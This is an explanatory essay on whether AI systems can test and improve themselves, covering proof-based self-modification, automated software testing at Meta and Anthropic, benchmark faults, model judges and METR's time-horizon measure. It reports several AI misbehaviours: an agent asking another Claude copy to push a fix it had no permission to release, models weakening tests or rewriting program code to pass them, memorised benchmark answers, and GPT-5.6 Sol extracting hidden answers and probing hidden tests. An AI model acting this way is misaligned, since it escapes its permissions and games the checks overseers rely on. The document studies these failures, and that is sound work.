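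Schmidhuber was not worried by improvements that can't be proved, because he thought humans could do little about them either. But engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof. Nobody has axioms that would prove a change in a language model's training data will make its answers more useful, but testing can give good evidence that it does. Later self-improving systems mostly test changes instead of proving that they help.

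The proofs a Gödel machine uses to check its own rewrites are also only as good as the axioms people give it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". The machine might prove that a rewrite would bring in more of these inputs, but the proof would not show that they correspond to anything people wanted.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

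In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another difficulty, which arises when the successor will also write proofs. Suppose a parent machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is designing a successor that follows the same rule. The parent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will find actions that its parent did not, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this kind of trust as a formal proof that the conclusions of all later agents will be true.

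Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents the parent machine from proving that its successor's proofs are reliable if both use the same axioms. The theorem covers any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. If it could prove this for the false statement 0 = 1, it could prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs, or those of a successor with the same axioms, are reliable.

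The parent could choose a successor with weaker axioms and prove that the successor's conclusions are reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker one of its own, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

One way around this is to keep a fixed checker. Before each action, the successor submits an actual proof, which the checker verifies line by line. This requires no general guarantee, but the machine can never replace the checker with one that accepts stronger axioms.

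The obstacle also depends on requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to machines that reason with probabilities. In results they describe as sketches, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport also show that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has no reason to prefer changing its later decisions. One result assumes that the machine's separate decisions never work against each other. They find this unsatisfying because the machine then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. Their work also concerns whether a machine keeps its way of making decisions, not whether its changes make it more capable.

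### Where checking is easier than making

Bach's regress assumes that a debugger must be more capable than the program it debugs. This is false for many tasks, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A person who tries each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to find that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to check it. The gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method for ordinary computers could recover them from the product within a lifetime.

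Formal proofs have the same property, since a machine can check each step, however much ingenuity it took to find the proof. So does the sorting program from the shop. Merge sort needs nearly 9,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 orders, but checking that the result is in sequence takes only 999. The checker also has to confirm that no order is missing or duplicated, which it can do by ticking off order numbers. And it can time the routine without understanding how it works.

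The shop could also run this check on every list it sorts in normal use, and go back to the old routine whenever the new one failed. It would then not need to know whether the new routine is correct for all possible lists, which is the kind of question Rice's theorem makes difficult.

Somebody still has to write the checker correctly. But it needs only a few lines of code, which a person can read, so it doesn't need another program to check it. It can also stay the same however often the sorting routine changes. People do this work once, at the start, and the loop can then run for thousands of rounds without them.

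This is already useful in AI development. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, names FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as systems that discover algorithms that feed back into AI development infrastructure. Both score candidate programs by running them.

### Improvement by trial

The regress also fails where a process can improve something without understanding it. Natural selection, Bach's own example, produced human intelligence by discarding what didn't work. He was right that it is slow and that it produced many narrow intelligences along the way. A computer can run trials much faster than animals reproduce, but it may need many trials.

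If the old version of a system completes 50% of its tasks and the new version completes 60%, testers need about 400 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the new version completes 51%, they need about 40,000. So even where trials work as a test, they require many more tasks as the improvements get smaller.

Evolution also did not need a written standard, because organisms that failed left fewer descendants. A program in a test environment has no such standard unless its designers supply one. Selection will then favour any program that passes their tests, including one that passes by reward hacking.

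### When the checks share blind spots

A machine without a reliable oracle might compensate by running more checks. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same faults. Suppose a new version contains 1,000 faults, and each check misses 10% of them. The first check leaves 100. If the second is independent of the first, it catches 90 of those and leaves 10, or 1% of the original faults. If it misses the same faults as the first, all 100 remain, which is still 10%.

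Most real cases fall between these extremes. In the middle column below, half of the faults each check misses are ones no check can detect, and the other misses are independent.

| Number of checks | Faults left if the checks are independent | Faults left if half the misses are shared | Faults left if all the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

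In the middle case, the second check removes almost everything that further checks could remove. A hundred more would still leave 50 faults.

Shared mistakes are a serious problem for a machine that tests itself, because the easiest second check is another copy of the same model. A different model may not help much if it learned from similar data, and models used as judges have biases of their own. Testers who compare separate versions of a program try to avoid shared mistakes by using different teams or different programming languages. A self-improving machine would likewise need checks that work in different ways. A timer, a proof checker and a trial on real equipment are unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

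### Where no outside standard exists

The regress argument still holds where a machine can rely only on its own judgement. Suppose a machine rewrites the part of itself that decides which research ideas are promising. The old version can grade the new one's choices, but if the new version has better judgement, the old one will sometimes reject good choices. If the new version grades itself, it will approve its own mistakes. A third version would have the same problem. The machine needs outside evidence, such as whether the chosen ideas worked, and this may take months or years to arrive.

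Bach's argument about specification raises a similar problem for testing intelligence as a whole. Andrew suggested that experts such as psychologists could question the machine and see whether it passed for human. Bach replied that ordinary tests are easy to fool. When he answered "true" to every question in an online intelligence test, he got an IQ score between 85 and 99. The experts would also have to find every critical fault before it caused a disaster, and a self-aware machine might resent being tested and decide to deceive them.

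Another commenter, Michael Bolton, thought an intelligent device should be able to answer an open question, such as one asking for seven interesting cultural differences between the British and the Brazilians. Today's language models do this easily, yet people still disagree about whether they are intelligent, so Bach was right that passing a test would not settle the question.

But self-improvement could begin with programming alone, as Chalmers suggested, where people can often measure the results. A machine could become a much better programmer even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it could think.

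The harder problem is that a test covers only what its designers thought to include. Bach's example was the insecticide DDT, which people once believed to be harmless to humans and the environment. A machine that measured only how well an insecticide killed insects could have improved DDT for years without detecting its other effects, because someone had to look outside the test to find them. Software can likewise pass its tests without doing what people need, and finding out what they need is often the hardest part of testing to automate.

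## How much software testing still needs people

In 2019 Jason Arbon, then chief executive of the testing company Test.ai, predicted an "AI testing singularity", the moment when software can test itself without human help. TechWell published a short statement of the idea before his keynote at a testers' conference that spring. In *Rise of the machines*, Arbon argued that testers spend all day making judgements and acting on them, which is the kind of behaviour machine learning copies. He also expected testing to benefit from the billions of dollars going into AI research. His singularity requires much less than Good's or Vinge's, because software could reach it without being more intelligent than people.

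Many testers disagreed. Arbon reports that they thought testing takes creativity, intuition and empathy, and that a machine that can't think can't replace a person's judgement. He replied that almost all leading AI researchers expected machines to match the human mind within a century, so testers had no reason to think testing was exempt. But that forecast doesn't tell a company what it can automate now. Arbon's more useful proposal was to break testing into separate activities and place each at one of three stages: "AI doesn't help", "AI helps" and "AI does it".

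Testing includes at least seven jobs, some more automated than others. Suppose the shop from the earlier example starts giving 10% off orders over £50.

| Job | What software can do | Where a person still steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what matters | Rank changes by risk and guess what each one is for | Say whether the discount applies before or after delivery charges |
| Writing tests | Draft tests from the code or from a description | Choose which drafts to keep |
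| Running tests | Run every test after each change | Rarely |
| Judging results | Detect crashes and filter out likely false alarms | Say whether a surprising price is a mistake |
| Repairing broken tests | Update the tests when the program changes | Check that the repair hasn't hidden a fault |
| Fixing the fault | Trace the cause and write a correction | Review the correction |
| Approving release | Approve changes with a low risk score | Decide on riskier changes, and set the limit |

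### Writing tests

Machines took over running software tests long ago, but writing the tests took much longer to automate. Developers store the tests alongside the program, and a server runs them whenever somebody proposes a change. Most are unit tests, which run one small piece of the program on a chosen input and check that it gives the expected result, for example that a £60 order costs £54 after a discount.

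Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, described an early industrial system, TestGen-LLM. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a file of existing tests, usually with the code they cover, and writes more.
2. The system tries to build each new test and discards any that won't build.
3. It runs the rest and discards any that fail.
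4. It runs each survivor five times, and discards any that doesn't pass every time.
5. It measures coverage, meaning which lines of the program the tests execute, and keeps only the tests that reach new lines.
6. An engineer reviews whatever is left.

In a trial on two Instagram features, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% raised coverage. When Meta used the system more widely, its engineers accepted 73% of the tests it recommended. That percentage includes only tests that had passed the filters, which removed three quarters of the model's output in the Instagram trial.

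Because step 3 discards failing tests, the system can't report faults already in the program. A failing test may have found a fault, but more often the test itself expects the wrong result, and without a test oracle the system can't distinguish the two. If the shop's code takes 20% off by mistake, a test that correctly expects £54 for a £60 order will fail and be discarded. A test that expects £48 will pass and, unless the reviewer notices, will later fail if someone corrects the discount.

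Newer models more often write tests that run, though results vary widely. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that when models were given plain prompts, only about half of their tests passed. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72% of 14,320 generated tests ran and contained more than a placeholder. The failure rate was 13% for GPT-5.4 but 65% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model.

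A test that runs may still miss faults. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared generated tests with existing human-written ones on 29 real bugs from Python programs. The generated tests caught 20 and the human-written tests caught five. The comparison favors the generated tests, because known bugs are usually ones that existing tests missed. The model also received relevant context for its tests, while the human tests were general-purpose. Still, the result suggests that generated tests can catch faults that a team's own tests miss.

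Acceptance is higher when a person tells the system what to test. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes NL2Test, a tool at a large consumer internet company. An engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as marking a hashtag as a favourite, then finding it on the profile page. The engineer also supplies a recording of the messages between the app and its servers while somebody carries out those steps. Simple rules remove background traffic from the recording, and a language model matches each step to a message. The tool then replaces details that change between sessions, such as identification numbers, and writes checks based on the expected outcome.

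NL2Test produced exactly the right test for 42 of 51 scenarios, and a draft that needed at most small edits for 50. Over nine months it generated 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 85% of them. The engineers didn't have to write the test code, but they still supplied the scenario and the expected outcome, which a program can't look up. The adoption rate doesn't include the time they spent describing scenarios and checking drafts, so it doesn't measure how many hours the tool saved.

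### Mutation testing and fuzzing

Coverage shows that a test runs a line of code, but not that the test would notice a mistake there. Mutation testing checks this by planting mistakes on purpose:

1. Copy the program and plant a small fault. In the shop's code, "over £50" might become "£50 or more".
2. Run the existing tests on the faulty copy, which testers call a mutant. A test with a £60 order passes on both versions, so it misses the fault.
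3. Write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. An order of exactly £50 will do.
4. Keep the test and delete the mutant.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can tell them apart. If prices are always in whole pence, for example, changing "over £50" to "£50.01 or more" makes no difference. Detecting every such case is impossible in general, for the reasons the previous section gave about comparing programs.

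Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model both to plant the faults and to write the tests. Their system, ACH, focused on faults that could leak private information. Across 10,795 units of code from seven Meta products, it planted 4,660 faults that no existing test caught and that seemed to change what the code did. From these it produced 571 new tests. Almost half, 277, covered no new lines of code, so a system that kept only tests that added coverage would have discarded them.

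Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that in 93 of them the model had only added a comment describing a bug, without changing the code that runs. These comments then misled a second model, whose job was to detect mutants that behaved identically to the original. On its own, the second model found 47% of them. After a simple program removed the added comments and discarded copies that were now identical to the original, the combined system found 96%. The program helped because, unlike the second model, it was not affected by text describing a fault.

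Engineers reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%, the same share as for TestGen-LLM. But the Messenger team accepted 90% and the WhatsApp team 56%, a gap that Foster and colleagues think may reflect the teams' different cultures. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the tests, so a rise from 73% at one company to 85% at another is weak evidence of progress. ACH also did not clearly save labour, because the engineers spent time reading tests that they might otherwise never have written. The benefit was better protection against privacy faults.

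Fuzzing needs less human attention. It searches for inputs that break the program:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as saved order files.
2. Alter them at random by changing, deleting or repeating characters.
3. Run the program on each altered file and watch for a crash or a freeze.
4. If a file reaches code that no earlier file reached, keep it and alter it further.
5. If the program crashes, save the file so that a developer can reproduce the fault.

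The fuzzer needs far fewer attempts if it keeps the files that reach new code. Suppose the program rejects any file that doesn't begin with the letters ORDR. Four random bytes would match about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But if the program checks one letter at a time, each correct letter leads it to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and can find all four letters in about a thousand attempts.

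A fuzzer can run for weeks unattended because a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. It would never find the error in the shop's 20% discount, because a program that charges the wrong price keeps running.

### Judging results

The newest of Meta's systems uses the failing tests that TestGen-LLM threw away. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for tests that pass on the current program and fail on a proposed change. Such a test shows that the change altered some behaviour, but this may have been deliberate. If the shop raises its discount threshold to £60, the old test for a £55 order will fail even though nothing is wrong.

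Their most productive method begins by guessing the purpose of the change:

1. A language model reads the new code with its title and summary, and works out what the engineer was trying to do.
2. It lists ways in which the attempt could go wrong.
3. It plants each of these faults in the old version and writes tests that catch them.
4. The system runs the tests on the real change and collects any that fail.

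This method found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined. A simpler method, which treated every change as a fault without guessing its purpose, did so for 4.0%. Across all methods, including three that ignored the change, 22,126 generated tests yielded 231 candidates.

Most candidates were false alarms, so Meta added automatic assessors. One was a panel of three language models, and another applied fixed rules, such as ignoring a failure when the test equipment had crashed. Becker and colleagues estimate that the panel cut the amount people had to review by about 70%. They place little weight on the panel's precision of over 98% at recognising false alarms, because a system that called every candidate a false alarm would score about as well.

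People then messaged 41 engineers about suspicious changes. They described what had changed, for example that a value used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. They didn't ask anyone to read a test. Eight of the messages concerned real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. Even at five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total.

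This saved work for the engineers who answered, although Meta's team had also examined 600 candidates by hand while developing the system. The system still relied on engineers' judgement, because only they could confirm whether the model had correctly guessed the purpose of a change.

Testers' opinions are consistent with this. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 64 practitioners, conducted in May and June 2025 independently of any tool vendor. Sixty agreed at least somewhat that generative AI reduces time or effort, and 48 agreed that its results are hard to evaluate or trust. Thirty had never used it for testing, so their answers are only expectations. Of the 34 who had, all agreed that it reduces time or effort, and 26 also found its results hard to evaluate or trust.

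One test lead preferred a few good tests to "hundreds of bad or irrelevant test cases". The survey collected opinions and did not measure hours worked. Dasanayake and colleagues leave open whether AI reduces the total effort or moves it from writing tests to checking and maintaining them.

### Repairing tests and fixing faults

When a test fails after a change, either the program is wrong or the test is out of date. A machine that has to make the test pass can always succeed by weakening it, which is reward hacking. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* reports a related problem in which the models sometimes wrote extra code that replaced parts of the existing program instead of fixing a generated test that wouldn't compile or run.

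Meta appears to take this risk seriously. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, an AI tool that handles routine maintenance, including repairing broken tests. About 3,000 of its changes enter the company's code each week, 59% of them without human revisions. Some kinds of RACER task can skip human review, but Meta still requires it for any task with "test" in its name, so that no machine alters the testing system unsupervised.

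Companies set similar limits on fixing faults. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, an AI agent investigates alerts from live systems. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes the agent in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. It reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes a fix, but it has no permission to release the fix. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another copy of Claude that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review step caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that limits must apply to what an agent can reach, including other agents, because instructions alone may not stop it.

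Automation has advanced faster in finding security faults than in fixing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within a few weeks. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now patching them fast enough. The count is Anthropic's own, but the shift is plausible because many copies of a model can search at once, while each patch needs someone to confirm the fault, correct it without breaking anything else, and get users to install the new version.

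### Approving changes

Most software teams propose changes to their shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before anyone merges them. Reviewers catch faults that the tests miss, and their approval has traditionally been the last human check before release.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a useful gain, but about two thirds would still have been missed by both. The figure also doesn't account for false alarms, which engineers would have had to read.

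Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement, describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from checking its users' identities. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the fault.

According to Clinton, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The company requires its reviewing agents to prove that each fault they report is real. It also tests new agents by trying to slip malicious changes past them, which amounts to mutation testing for reviewers. Clinton says several narrowly focused agents won't share blind spots. Separate instructions should help, but agents that run on the same model will probably still share some. People review a sample of the automatic approvals, and some parts of the code always need human approval.

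Meta has gone further in releasing changes without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, first checks who or what wrote a change and whether that source has a good record. A statistical model then estimates the change's risk, a language model reads the code, and a set of fixed checks runs before release. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. The released changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

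These rates are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews as well as a person, because Meta sends it changes that look safe. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, even before any review. The figures do show that Meta can release many simple changes without human review and without an obvious rise in failures. Unlike the acceptance rates for generated tests, they represent work that people no longer do. People still decide how much risk is acceptable, and each part of the company can set its own limit.

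The evidence on human review in open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at projects from AI developers, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

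The most detailed record of what happens to reviewers comes from a business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. After allowing for other changes at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI itself accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase. They regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

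The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
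| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Automated review did not reduce the work of human reviewers, who handled more than twice as many pull requests as before. They coped mainly by approving about twice as many without comment, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, although He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, whereas the open-source analysis did.

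Engineers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the company was now merging about nine times as many changes that no colleague had read as before.

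## How much testing of AI models still needs people

A language model is harder to test than ordinary software because nobody can write down everything it should do, so developers combine several kinds of test. The table lists six stages of testing a newly trained model, although laboratories differ in the order and also run many of the tests during training.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What people still do |
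|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tasks with fixed answers or hidden tests | A percentage score | Write the tasks and correct the faulty ones |
| Model judge | Answers and a marking guide | Grades or preferences | Write the guide and check a sample of the grades |
| Automated audit | A description of behaviour to look for | Scored transcripts | Choose the behaviour and read the worst transcripts |
| Expert probing | The model, often with fewer safeguards | Examples of failures | Most of the work |
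| Outside evaluation | Access to the model and to company information | An independent opinion on its risks | Interpret the evidence and write the report |
| Release decision | All the results so far | Release, restriction or delay | Decide |

Machines do most of the work in the first three stages, but people still have to find out whether those tests measure what they should.

### Benchmarks and their errors

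SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 tasks from open-source Python programs. The model receives a program's code and a report of a problem, and writes a correction. Nobody needs to mark the answers, because a server runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

Preparing the tasks took far more human work. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had each of 1,699 candidate tasks reviewed by three engineers, and kept 500. Many faulty tasks still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in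 59.4% of these tasks.

In one task, the tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the instructions. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail for using a different name. In another task, the tests covered three problems but the instructions described only one.

About 82 of the benchmark's tasks (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for genuine improvement. But models sometimes solved the faulty tasks too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning included a detail that was missing from the instructions but appeared in the program's release notes. A system that used this benchmark to guide its own improvement would be rewarded partly for what it remembered from training.

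OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Scores on its 731 public tasks had jumped from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by reading the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

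If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Another reason is that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding this.

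Even mathematics tests, whose problems have definite answers, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems, removed 12 and released the corrected version in June.

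AI's part in this work grew within a few months. In February, engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wrote that it had taken several large labelling campaigns. By the summer, AI was searching for faults first and people were confirming what it found. Experts had already approved both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so human review had not been reliable either.

### Model judges

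Many answers, such as summaries or advice, have no reference answer to compare them with. Laboratories often grade these with a model judge, which receives a question and two answers, usually with a marking guide, and picks the better answer. The judge can grade far more answers than people could read, so people check only a sample.

Researchers test a judge by having people grade the same pairs of answers and counting how often the judge and the people agree. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Random guessing would give 50%. When the experts disagree, there is no settled answer to check the judge against.

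High average agreement can also hide a consistent bias. Zheng's team showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when the verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Researchers can correct for this by testing both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

Judges also tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval is a test that compares models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. In 2024, the same version of GPT-4 won 64% of these comparisons when told to write long answers and 23% when told to write short ones. AlpacaEval now adjusts its scores for length.

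A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure because its answers may really be better. Human votes provide a comparison. In Zheng's experiment, GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, but the team had too little data to be sure of the cause.

Those judges are now old, but in 2026 the SWE-Bench Pro audit compared experienced engineers with AI agents working alongside a researcher. The engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the tasks flagged as broken in the agent review. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Such tests let bad solutions pass, so a self-improving machine that also overlooked them would tend to overestimate its progress.

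A second judge helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. A judge's standards can also drift when a training loop uses it repeatedly, which is a problem for models that train on their own output.

### Automated audits and expert probing

A benchmark asks every model the same questions. In an automated audit, one model questions another and changes its approach according to the replies. OpenAI used this method to find out whether models had memorised tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

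1. GPT-5 received a task, its hidden tests and the human-written solution.
2. It questioned another model over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details of the task.
3. After each turn, a model judge rated how much the other model had revealed.
4. Where the evidence of memorisation was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

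The fourth step matters because the questioner already had the answer. OpenAI found strong evidence of memorisation in models from all three companies it tested: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Machines did the questioning and the first round of grading, but people designed the test and knew what memorisation would look like.

Anthropic has released two more general auditing tools. Petri, released in October 2025, starts from a short instruction, such as to check whether a model will help conceal a fraud. An auditor model plays the user and invents the replies of any software the tested model tries to use. If one line of questioning reveals nothing, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcripts for problems such as deception and flattery, so that researchers can read the worst ones first.

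Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company releasing clean water into the ocean. A judge model can count such reports, but people have to decide when a model should report anyone at all.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models write the scenarios, run the conversations and score the results. To check the scoring, Anthropic compared it with human labels on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. This is good agreement, but the sample is small. This correlation also compares only rankings, so a model could rank every transcript correctly and still score them all too leniently.

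Automated audits look for behaviour that somebody has already described, so experts are more useful for finding problems nobody has anticipated. A virologist may recognise a dangerous detail that a general-purpose judge model would miss, or see that an alarming answer wouldn't work. AI laboratories often give experts a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to answer. Once an expert has found a failure, an auditor model can search for variations of it much faster than a person could.

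### Measuring models in human working time

A score of 80% on a benchmark doesn't show how large a job a model can do. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure that does in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

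1. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
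4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task.

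A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time across such tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

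Running the evaluation still takes people one to two weeks, although METR says the model's attempts should in theory take about a day. Staff choose and adjust the harness, repair broken equipment and correct faulty tasks. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people then review them.

The measure also has a ceiling, because METR can't find where a model starts to fail unless some tasks are too hard for it. The enlarged set METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also groups the 228 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would.

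Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The plausible range was 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would let the test measure more capable models, but they take much more human time. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take five years of working time. As long as the test measures tasks by how long people take to do them, better models make this kind of test harder to automate.

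Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) also points out that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with internal data from AI companies. He estimates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks at OpenAI only when they take a person about 16 minutes, roughly 1/33 of the length extrapolated from METR's results. Part of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The estimate also includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Even so, the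 gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to discover the hidden tests.

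| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

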